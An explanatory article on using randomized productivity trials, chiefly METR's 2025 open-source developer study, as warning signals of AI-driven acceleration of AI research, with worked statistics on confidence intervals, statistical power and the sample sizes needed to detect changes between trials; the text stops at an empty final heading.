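# Randomized productivity trials as warning signals of faster AI research: cost, statistical power and lag

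## What a productivity trial measures and what it should warn of

A randomized productivity trial measures how much AI tools change the time people need for their work. Researchers collect a set of tasks, randomly decide whether people may use AI on each one, and compare the hours taken. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists such trials among the leading indicators of whether AI could take over AI research. One advantage of these trials is that an AI company can tune a model to a published test more easily than it can make other people finish real work sooner. But trials are slow, and the automation of AI research may advance quickly while one is still running.

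### AI research acceleration

AI research acceleration means faster progress in building AI systems that comes from using AI in the research. That research consists of choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results, and AI can already do parts of each. Chan and colleagues describe the feedback loop that worries people, in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable AI systems, which then find further improvements, with many copies working in parallel around the clock. They also describe the main factors that could slow this loop: experiments need computing power, which faster programming does not create, and organizations take time to fit new tools into their work. How much these factors would slow it is an open question. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated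 AI research could compress many years of progress into months. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models and ran the best-known productivity trials.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold for faster AI research in the July 2026 safety policy of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and if the extra speed plausibly comes from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, concluded in November that the company had already crossed the threshold.

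That investigation estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and is 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

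A warning is most useful before the acceleration is large, because responses to it do not speed up along with the research. A company has to judge whether its staff can still review what its AI systems produce, and whether to move people into safety work. Governments have to decide what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and legislation takes as long as it usually does. Independent evaluators need their own measure because most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks comes from the companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* for the Associated Press.

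Warnings may come late. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR judged the catastrophic risk from those models to be low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains as one of the gaps in the field.

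### Why chance assignment matters

If a company's programmers finish tasks in half the time when they use AI, that is only weak evidence that AI speeds them up. The fastest programmers may also be the keenest users, or everyone may use AI for the easy tasks and do the hard ones by hand. The ideal comparison would have the same person do the same task with and without AI, with no memory of the first attempt. This is impossible, so the researcher sees only one of the two possible completion times for each task.

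A randomized trial gets around this by comparing averages. Permission to use AI is the treatment, and the tasks or people that go without it are the control group, here called the AI-free condition. A coin flip assigns each task to one of the two groups. Apart from luck, this spreads differences in task difficulty, working speed and enthusiasm for AI evenly across the groups, along with differences that no one thought to record. If the averages then differ by more than luck can explain, the treatment is the remaining explanation. Researchers can also randomize people instead of tasks, so that some participants work with AI throughout and others never do.

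The logic holds only if the researchers define the tasks before random assignment, as METR did in its first trial (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Earlier studies counted lines of code or completed tasks. AI can inflate both, because it writes wordier code for the same job and people who use it may split one job into several.

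The control group also has to work without AI throughout the trial. An expert whom Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomized controlled trial) expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where a patient outside the treatment group probably has no way to get the drug. Participants in an AI trial can easily open a chatbot in their browser. The trial must also define what counts as working without AI. Becker and colleagues banned generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but allowed search engines, some of which use AI in the background.

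Productivity trials cannot give the control group a placebo, as drug trials can, because programmers always know whether an AI is helping them. The measured effect therefore includes any effect that their expectations of AI have on their work.

### The time ratio, the speed-up factor and the confidence interval

For example, a developer has eight bugs to fix, and coin flips assign four to each condition. The four with AI allowed take 1, 2, 2 and 3 hours, an average of 2. The other four, fixed without AI, take 2, 3, 5 and 6 hours, an average of 4. The time ratio is the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time without it, here 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. The speed-up factor is the inverse, 4 ÷ 2 = 2x.

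A time ratio below 1 means that AI saves time, and one above 1 that it costs time. With the AI-free average held at 4 hours, the two measures line up like this:

| Average with AI allowed | Time ratio | Change in time | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.76 hours | 1.19 | 19% more | 0.84x |
| 4 hours | 1.00 | none | 1x |
| 3.2 hours | 0.80 | 20% less | 1.25x |
| 2 hours | 0.50 | 50% less | 2x |
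| 1 hour | 0.25 | 75% less | 4x |

The percentages are easy to misread. Taking 20% less time is a speed-up of 1.25x, not 1.2x, and the gap between these two figures widens quickly further down the table. Becker and colleagues report the time ratio minus one, so their −50% is a time ratio of 0.50.

A published figure also depends on what the researchers compared. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a model-training script run faster. Those who worked with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a reported speed-up of 1.8x. Both groups had AI, so the 1.8x excludes whatever Opus 4.6 already contributed. A speed-up in people's own work also differs from a speed-up in AI research, because a lab whose programmers work twice as fast may still spend most of the week waiting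 for experiments to finish.

The 0.50 from eight bugs may be partly due to chance, because the coin flips may have put the harder bugs in the AI-free condition. A confidence interval expresses this doubt as a range of true values that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. A 95% level means that if researchers ran the same trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the eight bugs, a standard calculation on the logarithms of the times gives a 95% interval for the time ratio from about 0.22 to 1.16. So AI might make this developer more than four times as fast, or somewhat slower. Since the interval includes 1, the trial has not shown that AI makes a difference.

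The interval accounts only for chance. If participants cheat, or if the developers who gain most from AI stay out of the trial, the estimate can be badly off without the interval showing it.

### Human uplift studies

In AI policy, experiments of this kind are usually called "human uplift studies". Paskov and colleagues use the term for randomized trials, and for similar designs without full randomization, that measure how AI changes human performance on a task. They call the term a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. Usage also varies. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, note that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift to the harm that bad actors could do with AI, while OpenAI has used the word for the gain from one model version to the next.

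Most human uplift studies are not about the speed of AI research. The interviews by Paskov and colleagues covered 16 studies, and the largest group, six, dealt with biology and biological risk. The others were on software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine, the social sciences and other fields. Seven of the 16 looked in some way at worst-case misuse, where the question is whether AI lets someone do a dangerous thing at all, not how many hours it saves. A headline about "uplift" may therefore concern something other than productivity.

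### Two quicker sources of evidence

Benchmarks are the fastest alternative. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a model attempts on its own, usually with automatic scoring, and a company can run one as soon as a model exists. For the benchmark in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers recorded how long skilled humans need for each task. Human time predicted model success well, so a model can be rated by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR added that the link between such progress and real-world impact was unclear. Chan and colleagues give possible reasons: real research has vague goals and messy feedback, test questions leak into training data, models reach the top of the scale, and a model working alone differs from a person working with one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three metrics, concentrated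 in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which also makes the fields easy to train on, so other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Asking researchers how much they think AI speeds up or improves their work is nearly as quick, and a company can do it every month. Their estimates, called self-reported uplift, cover real work, including the parts that no benchmark measures. But people seem to be poor judges of this. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had raised it by 19%. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its risk report of February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed that report and concluded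 that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The reviewers objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited their own earlier difficulty in getting well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. A survey might still detect a trend if its bias stays constant, but there is no strong reason to assume that it does.

### Early and often, or slow and sound

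A trial avoids the worst of these faults because it measures people at work and does not depend on their opinion of the tools. To serve as a warning, though, it has to meet two conflicting demands.

The warning must come early, while the effect is still small and hard to detect. Suppose the trial above had a hundred tasks in each condition instead of four, with the same scatter in the times. An estimated time ratio of 0.50 would then have an interval of about 0.44 to 0.57, which is well below 1. An estimate of 0.90, which is closer to what one would hope to catch at the start of an acceleration, would have an interval of about 0.79 to 1.03, so the researchers could not rule out that AI had no effect. An earlier warning therefore requires a bigger trial, which takes longer to run.

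A warning signal must also be updated often, because every new model can change the result. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model at little cost. To repeat a trial, they have to recruit and pay people again, and the results are still hard to compare with the last trial's because the participants differ and everyone has had more practice with AI. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. They write that rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion, during which both the AI system and the question worth asking can change.

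Above all, a trial needs people who will work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's second trial gave an unreliable signal, mainly because a growning number of developers did not want to work without AI. Such people become harder to recruit as the tools become more useful, and the developers who decline are probably the ones whom AI speeds up most.

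## How a trial is run: the METR study of early 2025

In early 2025 METR could still recruit programmers willing to do about half their tasks without AI. Sixteen took part in its first trial, which ran from February to June. Nearly every step of the procedure guards against a particular error.

### Recruiting the developers

Becker and colleagues looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects. These developers would already know their code well, so the trial would measure skilled work and not time spent learning an unfamiliar program. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey. METR kept about 20 who had enough time and enough experience of their project, and several dropped out early. The remaining 16 had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a popular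 machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language.

METR paid developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task because developers might then have split their tasks or submitted worse code. Ruben Bloom, a participant, later wrote about the trial in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* (2025), and a reader objected that hourly pay rewards slow work. It does, but in both conditions, so it would distort the time ratio only if it slowed developers more in one of them.

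Each developer also got a short training call and, if they needed one, a subscription to Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Only 44% had used Cursor before. The training was meant to ensure that any slowdown wasn't just due to developers not knowing how to use the tool.

### Fixing the tasks before the coin flip

Each developer then listed real work their project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked for at least ten tasks, each taking two hours or less if possible. Once the list was ready, METR used a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it.

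Listing the tasks before the coin flip is the most important choice in the design, because the flip then cannot affect which tasks are on the list. Developers who already knew they could use AI might pick the tedious tasks that it handles well, and the average time in the AI-allowed group would then fall even if AI saved no time on any given task.

A task can still grow after random assignment, since a developer with AI may decide to add more tests or tidy up neighbouring code. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though chance could easily produce a difference of that size in such noisy data. Those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if growth explained the extra time.

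Developers can also keep a task off the list. Bloom left out tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended work where AI might have helped more. The coin flip makes the two groups of listed tasks comparable, but those tasks may still not represent everything a developer does.

Before the coin flip, developers also forecast how long each task would take them with AI and without it. The forecasts recorded what developers expected of AI before they saw any results, and gave METR a measure of each task's difficulty that the flip could not have influenced.

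### Doing the work and counting the hours

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, so the trial measured the effect of having AI available, not of being required to use it. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Developers also chose the order of their tasks. This kept the work natural but left a small weakness in the design, because someone might have done the AI-free tasks first, while fresh. METR heard no reports of this but could not rule it out.

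The developers usually recorded their screens, which let METR check whether they followed the rules. METR paid people to label 143 hours of video, about 29% of the total working time. Roughly every ten seconds, the labelers noted whether the developer was writing code, reading, prompting an AI, waiting for it or doing something else.

When the code was ready, the developer submitted it to the project, usually for another contributor to review, and made any changes the reviewer requested. This held tasks in both conditions to roughly the same standard. Without it, AI could appear to save time by producing code that someone else would later have to repair. Developers reported the hours they worked before and after review, excluding the days they spent waiting for a reviewer. Tasks with AI allowed needed an average of 15 minutes of work after review, compared with 9 minutes for the others, but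 this difference may be due to chance.

### The result, and how 34% became 19%

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, a time ratio of 1.19. METR (2026) later gave the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%. The interval barely excludes zero, and its width means that a trial of this size would miss most small effects.

A plain comparison of average times gives a much larger slowdown of 34%, mainly because random assignment put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes *without* AI, against 106 minutes for the AI-free tasks. Chance often produces an imbalance like this, but it exaggerates the slowdown.

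Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a regression, which estimates the effect of AI while holding the forecast constant:

log(actual time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The regression finds the values of a, b and d that best fit the 246 tasks. The d term accounts for the differences in difficulty that developers foresaw, and b is the estimated effect of allowing AI. Because the equation uses logarithms, the ratio of time with AI allowed to time without it is e to the power of b. A b of about 0.174 gives a ratio of 1.19.

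By a rough calculation, task difficulty explains most of the 15-point difference. The AI-allowed tasks were forecast to be about 9% harder (116 ÷ 106), and adjusting for that lowers the ratio from 1.34 to about 1.22. The last few points probably come from the logarithms, which give a handful of very long tasks less weight than a plain average does.

It is hard to argue that this after-the-fact adjustment was a way of getting a desired answer, because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip and the adjustment made the surprising result smaller. It also makes the estimate more precise. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, so the forecasts explain a good part of the variation in actual times that would otherwise hide the effect of AI.

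### What everyone expected

Before the trial, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After months of experience, they still estimated that it had saved 20%. METR also described the design to outside experts and paid them for accurate predictions. On average, the 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

METR (2025) considered this gap a more robust finding than the slowdown itself, and thought about making it the headline. The gap is more robust because the true slowdown could be close to zero, but even the most favourable end of the interval, 2% more time, is far from the 20% saving that developers believed in. METR also suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models, while the misjudgement probably would. It still put the slowdown in the title of its main chart, because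 it had measured a real effect and did not want to play down a result that fitted poorly with its own earlier work on AI capabilities.

The forecasts were still somewhat informative. AI caused no slowdown on the third of tasks where developers expected it to help most, and the less they expected it to help, the more it slowed them down. They seem to have had a fair idea of which tasks AI was relatively useful for but a poor idea of whether it was useful overall, which is the judgement that a warning about faster AI research depends on. METR has kept using surveys. In May 2026, it called them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence because they can address some questions that other methods can't (METR, 2026).

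### Checking the slowdown

Because so few people expected a slowdown, METR looked for ways in which the trial might have produced one by accident. Several of the checks consist of repeating the analysis with different data or assumptions:

| Analysis | Extra time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Plain ratio of average times | 34% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR randomized by another method | 20% |
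| Only developers who left no assigned task unfinished | 21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors in both conditions | 24% |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported hours | 25% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing review times | 14% to 23% |

The screen-recording figure covers only some of the tasks. For those tasks, the reported hours give 24%. The last row concerns 27 tasks that no one had reviewed by the end of the trial. METR normally assigned these tasks the average review time for their condition. As a test, it added an hour to each unreviewed task in one condition and nothing to those in the other, then did the reverse.

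Developers rarely cheated by using AI on AI-free tasks. Labellers found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of these tasks, and METR had already excluded one developer who cheated widely. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, points out that cheating could hide an effect of AI but could hardly turn a speed-up into a slowdown. The same is true of developers not using AI when it was allowed, which happened in about one in six of the recordings that METR checked.

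Unfinished tasks could bias the result more, because AI-free work would look faster than it was if developers had abandoned the hardest AI-free tasks. But they left 7 AI-free tasks and 6 AI-allowed tasks unfinished. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task turned out to be too hard, and told METR that the ban on AI was not the reason.

Newman also considers whether people worked extra hard without AI to outdo it. That motivation would probably fade as the novelty wore off, but the slowdown showed no sign of fading.

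The checks are fairly convincing for these 16 developers and the tasks they listed, but less helpful for judging whether another 16 developers would give the same result. When Becker and colleagues calculated the uncertainty as if the developers were a random draw from a larger group, one of their methods gave a somewhat wider interval. With the lower end at only +2%, the interval would not have to widen much to include zero.

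### Why AI might have cost time

The slowdown is surprising because participants could have stopped using AI if they noticed it was slowing them down. The most likely explanation is that they didn't notice. METR thinks this over-optimism about AI is one of five factors, out of 21 candidates, that probably contributed to the slowdown.

The others concern how well the tools suited the work. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and AI made changes in the wrong places. Much of what a contributor needs to know about the projects was never written down, so the AI had no access to it. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In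 the labelled recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent time prompting, waiting and checking instead, and were idle somewhat more.

METR found unclear evidence on ten more factors. Some developers said that being in an experiment made them use AI more than was sensible. Others found the work less tiring with AI, which may be worth some lost time. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. METR found evidence against the remaining six factors, including cheating, unfinished tasks and outdated models.

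The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the main result, because each rests on a small part of the data. For example, one developer's data changed the estimate of whether practice helps. At first only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and belonged in the same group. Adding the second developer's tasks reduced the apparent speed-up to roughly zero. Estimates for single developers are also imprecise, and METR's interval for Bloom ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speed-up.

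### Earlier trials with set tasks

Earlier randomized trials had found that AI saves programmers time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelancers in 2022 and had them all write the same toy web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. That is 55.8% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%), or a speed-up of about 2.3x. Faster freelancers earned more, from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, which makes Copilot.

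Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task. They had to add a logging service to unfamiliar code, spread over ten files. Engineers with three of Google's AI features took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for the rest. After adjusting for experience and working habits, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, but the interval for the time ratio ran from 0.60 to 1.03, so the result does not rule out zero effect. The researchers acknowledge a risk of bias because they were testing their own team's tools.

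Giving everyone the same task removes differences in difficulty and makes timing easy, but the result then depends heavily on the task chosen. A simple web server is close to ideal for AI, since its training data probably contains many similar programs and the code only has to pass a dozen automatic tests. Nobody in either trial had years of knowledge of the code for AI to improve on. METR's developers did, and their code also had to satisfy the project's reviewers. These differences in setting probably explain much of the contrast in results. Better tools cannot explain it, since the older trials used older AI and found larger gains.

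Freelancers in the trial by Peng and colleagues also misjudged the effect of AI, but they underestimated it. They estimated a gain of 35%, well below the measured one. Subtracting a fixed amount from survey estimates to correct for optimism would have made these estimates worse.

### A snapshot of early 2025

Becker and colleagues caution that their result does not show that AI slows down most programmers, or that it would slow down these 16 on a small new project or in unfamiliar code. They studied only software development, and little of that was AI research. Two projects for building and running language models, GPT-NeoX and Hugging Face's Transformers, supplied 12 of the 246 tasks. The trial also did not test more elaborate ways of using the same models, such as having several agents attempt a task and picking the best attempt.

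The study's most important limit is its date. Developers finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and Newman notes that none of them had yet adopted agentic tools such as Claude Code, which carry out longer tasks on their own. The trial paper mentions early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects but left out tests and documentation that the maintainers required. Closing that gap would have removed much of the checking and repair that took up developers' time.

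When the result came out in July 2025, Bloom already thought the newer models were so much better that citing the figure three months later would be a mistake. METR started its second trial that August to update the figure.

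## How many developers and tasks a trial needs

METR's first trial had 246 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI ran from 2% to 39% more time. Researchers can estimate roughly how wide such an interval will be before a trial starts, and so how small an effect the trial could detect. The calculation also shows that a trial large enough to detect an effect of AI may be far too small to detect that the effect has grown, which an early warning requires.

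### From scatter to sample size

The calculation uses the natural logarithm of each task's time, as the regression by Becker and colleagues did. On this scale, halving the time always subtracts 0.69, whether the task takes twenty minutes or five hours, and a 1.2x speed-up subtracts 0.18. The effect of AI is then the average log time with AI allowed minus the average log time without it.

Suppose a trial has N tasks, half in each condition, and the log times within each condition have a standard deviation of σ (the usual measure of scatter). The average of N/2 tasks has a variance, or squared standard deviation, of σ² ÷ (N/2). Because the two averages vary independently, their variances add up to 4σ² ÷ N. The square root of this sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect due to chance alone:

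standard error = 2σ ÷ √N

Researchers therefore need four times as many tasks to halve the standard error.

By convention, a trial detects an effect if its 95% interval excludes zero. This happens when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the trial would detect it only half the time, because chance moves the estimate down as often as up. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. The chance of detecting a true effect is the trial's statistical power, and the smallest effect that it has 80% power to detect is its minimum detectable effect:

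minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error = 5.6σ ÷ √N

Turned around, this gives the number of tasks:

N = (5.6σ ÷ effect)²

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) derives the same standard error and factor of 2.8. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, gives a version of the calculation for groups of unequal size. A slightly uneven split adds little to the standard error. METR's split of 136 to 110 made it less than 1% larger than an even split would have.

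We can work out the remaining unknown, σ, from METR's published interval. On a log scale, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.33. This width is 3.92 standard errors (twice 1.96), so the standard error is about 0.079. With 246 tasks, that implies a σ of about 0.62 after adjusting for developers' forecasts. It was therefore quite normal for a task to take nearly twice as long as its forecast suggested, or little more than half as long.

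With this amount of scatter, and if every task counts as an independent piece of evidence, the formula gives the following numbers:

| True speed-up factor | Time ratio | Tasks for 80% power | Power of a 246-task trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 0.91 | about 1,300 | 23% |
| 1.2x | 0.83 | about 360 | 64% |
| 1.4x | 0.71 | about 105 | 99% |
| 2x | 0.50 | about 25 | over 99% |

The number of tasks needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks. The smallest figure, 25, is slightly too low because researchers also have to estimate the scatter from those few tasks. *Sample size and design for continuous outcomes* recommends a correction for very small samples, which would add a few tasks to that figure.

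The 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power in these calculations are conventions. They favour caution about claiming an effect because, as J-PAL points out, they make missing a real effect four times as likely as a false alarm when there is none. Kelly and colleagues want a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for trials of AI, because early mistakes could mislead a new field. That would raise the number of tasks needed to detect a 1.2x speed-up from 360 to about 610. A warning system could arguably use a looser standard, since overlooking an acceleration may do more harm than investigating a false alarm. If researchers tested only for a speed-up and accepted a 10% false-alarm rate, a little over 200 tasks would be enough.

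### What forecasts and repeated measurement save

Adjusting for the developers' forecasts, as METR did in its first trial, reduces σ. If a forecast has a correlation of r with the actual time, the adjustment removes a share r² of the variance. Becker and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59, so the adjustment removes roughly 35%. Without it, the trial would have needed about 380 tasks for the same precision. This assumes that the correlation is similar for log times. A forecast takes a developer a minute or two and a task takes about two hours, so collecting forecasts improves precision with much less developer time than adding tasks.

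Having each developer work in both conditions helps in a similar way. If some developers worked only with AI and others only without it, a few unusually fast people in one group could look like an effect of AI. When everyone does both, differences in working speed largely cancel out, but not completely, because random assignment can give a developer more tasks in one condition than the other. One developer in METR's trial completed nine tasks with AI allowed and two without. METR initially tried to prevent such imbalances by randomizing tasks in blocks, but stopped because the developers' task lists were too short.

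The regression can remove the remaining differences by estimating each developer's average speed, but that would have added little here. Becker and colleagues found that once they accounted for the forecast, who did a task explained very little about how long it took, presumably because slower developers also forecast longer times.

If participants cheat by using AI on AI-free tasks, the two conditions become more alike and the trial needs more tasks. If they cheated on half of the AI-free tasks, the measured effect would be half as large, and the trial would need four times as many tasks to detect it. At the rate METR found in its recordings, 3 cases in 54, it would need only about 12% more.

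### Why more tasks from the same developers stop helping

The table above covers only AI's effect on these particular developers. Becker and colleagues calculated their main interval on the same basis, because they randomized tasks and did not draw the developers at random from a larger group. But a warning has to apply to more people than the 16 who took part. AI may help some developers more than others, so a different 16 might give a different average.

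Let J be the number of developers and τ the standard deviation of AI's true effect from one developer to another, again in logarithms. For a trial in which everyone does a similar number of tasks, half of them with AI, the squared standard error is approximately:

τ² ÷ J + 4σ² ÷ N

More tasks shrink only the second term. The first depends on how many different people take part, and no amount of extra work from the same people reduces it. For illustration, suppose τ is 0.25, so that a developer's own time ratio is typically about a quarter above or below the average:

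| Developers | Tasks | Standard error | Smallest detectable cut in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 246 | 0.101 | 25% |
| 16 | 492 | 0.084 | 21% |
| 16 | 984 | 0.074 | 19% |
| 16 | unlimited | 0.063 | 16% |
| 64 | 984 | 0.050 | 13% |

Giving the same 16 developers four times as many tasks lowers the smallest cut the trial can detect from 25% to 19%. If the extra tasks come from new developers instead, it falls to 13%. But adding developers costs more than adding tasks because each new developer must be recruited and trained. J-PAL describes the same trade-off for villages and schools, where interviewing one more person in a village costs less than adding a village.

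Nobody knows the true value of τ. Twelve of METR's 16 developers were slower with AI and four were faster, but the scatter in task times would have made about five appear faster even if AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%. The data are therefore compatible with a τ of zero. They are also compatible with a fairly large τ, because the estimates for single developers are so rough. One developer completed 28 tasks and another only two, and the five busiest completed 112 of the 246.

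Differences between developers matter even more if researchers randomize people instead of tasks, because each developer's working speed then no longer cancels out of the comparison. J-PAL's guide gives a multiplier for the required sample, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of tasks per person and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between people. With 15 tasks per developer and an ICC of only 0.07, the trial needs about twice as many tasks. METR (2026) lists lower power as a drawback of this design, which it is considering for future trials.

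### What METR's trials could detect

The same conversion from interval to standard error works for METR's second trial, which had 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. The last two columns below are not METR's own figures but calculations from its published intervals:

| Group | Change in time (95% interval) | Standard error | Smallest detectable cut in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +2% to +39% | 0.079 | 20% (1.25x) |
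| Second trial, 47 new developers | −15% to +9% | 0.063 | 16% (1.2x) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −38% to +9% | 0.144 | 33% (1.5x) |

The second trial was much larger than the first, with more than 800 tasks, but not much more precise. Combining its two groups gives a standard error of about 0.058, whereas 800 tasks with the same scatter as in the first trial would have given about 0.044. The implied σ is about 0.82, compared with 0.62 in the first trial, which would make all the sample sizes in the first table nearly 1.8 times as large.

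This may be partly because the new developers worked on a wider range of projects. Some participants also told METR that they found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running, and such errors add scatter. Part of the increase may also come from the method, if METR's later intervals account for differences between developers. If agents do make task times noisier, trials will need to be larger to match the precision they had in early 2025.

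A small trial also exaggerates the effects it detects. To count as detected, an estimate from METR's first trial had to be at least 1.96 × 0.079 = 0.155 from zero on the log scale, which means a slowdown of at least 17% or a cut in time of at least 14%. If the true speed-up were 1.1x, a trial of this size would detect it 23% of the time, and the detected estimates would average about 1.22x, more than twice the true effect on the log scale. Gelman gives a worse example, a study with 10% power whose significant results are on average more than three times too large.

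METR measured a 19% slowdown, only just above the 17% needed for significance, so the true slowdown could well have been smaller.

### A warning depends on the change between trials

A single trial estimates how much AI helps at one point in time. To find out whether AI's contribution is growing, researchers need at least two trials, and both estimates contain error. The standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two equally precise trials, that is about 1.4 times the standard error of either one.

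The larger problem is that a change in the speed-up is usually smaller than the speed-up itself. Suppose AI speeds developers up by 1.2x in one year and 1.4x in the next. On a log scale, the speed-up grows from 0.182 to 0.336, a change of 0.154. To detect this change with 80% power, the standard error of the difference must be at most 0.154 ÷ 2.8 = 0.055, so each trial needs a standard error of at most 0.039. With the scatter from METR's first trial, this takes about 1,000 tasks per trial, or 2,000 in total. A single trial needs only about 105 tasks to detect a 1.4x speed-up with the same power.

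The ratio of 19 to 1 is close to Gelman's rule of thumb that detecting an interaction takes 16 times the sample needed to detect the overall effect. An interaction is a difference between two effects, such as a drug's effect on women and its effect on men. In a study of fixed size, the estimate of this difference has twice the standard error of the estimate of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times the sample. Gelman assumes the difference is only half that large, which multiplies the required sample by four again.

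A thousand tasks per trial is probably an underestimate. With the scatter implied by METR's second trial, each trial needs nearly 1,800. If each trial recruits new developers and τ is 0.25, as above, each also needs more than 41 developers, even with unlimited tasks. Inviting the same developers back would help, because differences between them would partly cancel out, but they would also have had more practice with AI by the second trial.

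Two trials the size of METR's first would have about 28% power to detect a rise from 1.2x to 1.4x. To be detected reliably, the rise would have to reach about 1.64x. Adding trials in between helps little. If METR ran five evenly spaced trials of 246 tasks each and fitted a straight line through the results, the standard error of the total change would be about 0.10, compared with 0.11 for the first and last trials alone. The extra trials would mainly show when the effect grew.

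### When small trials are good enough

These discouraging numbers apply to small changes. A trial needs only about 25 tasks to detect a 2x speed-up, and even the 10 returning developers in METR's second trial would almost certainly have been enough to reveal one if their tasks had been representative. Detecting a doubling from 1.2x to 2.4x would take about 50 tasks in each of two trials. Low power therefore mostly delays confirmation of a large acceleration rather than hiding it.

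The delay depends on how fast the speed-up factor grows. Two trials of 246 tasks can detect growth by a factor of about 1.37, and two trials of 1,000 tasks can detect growth by 1.17. If the speed-up factor doubled every year, it would grow by 1.37 in about five and a half months and by 1.17 in just under three. Quadrupling the number of tasks would therefore give the warning less than three months earlier, and running the larger trial might use up much of that time. If the speed-up factor grew by only 20% a year, the larger trials would give the warning more than ten months earlier.

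Large samples are therefore most useful when AI's effect grows slowly. If it grows quickly, a smaller trial that finishes sooner may give an earlier warning.

### Did the effect change between METR's two trials?

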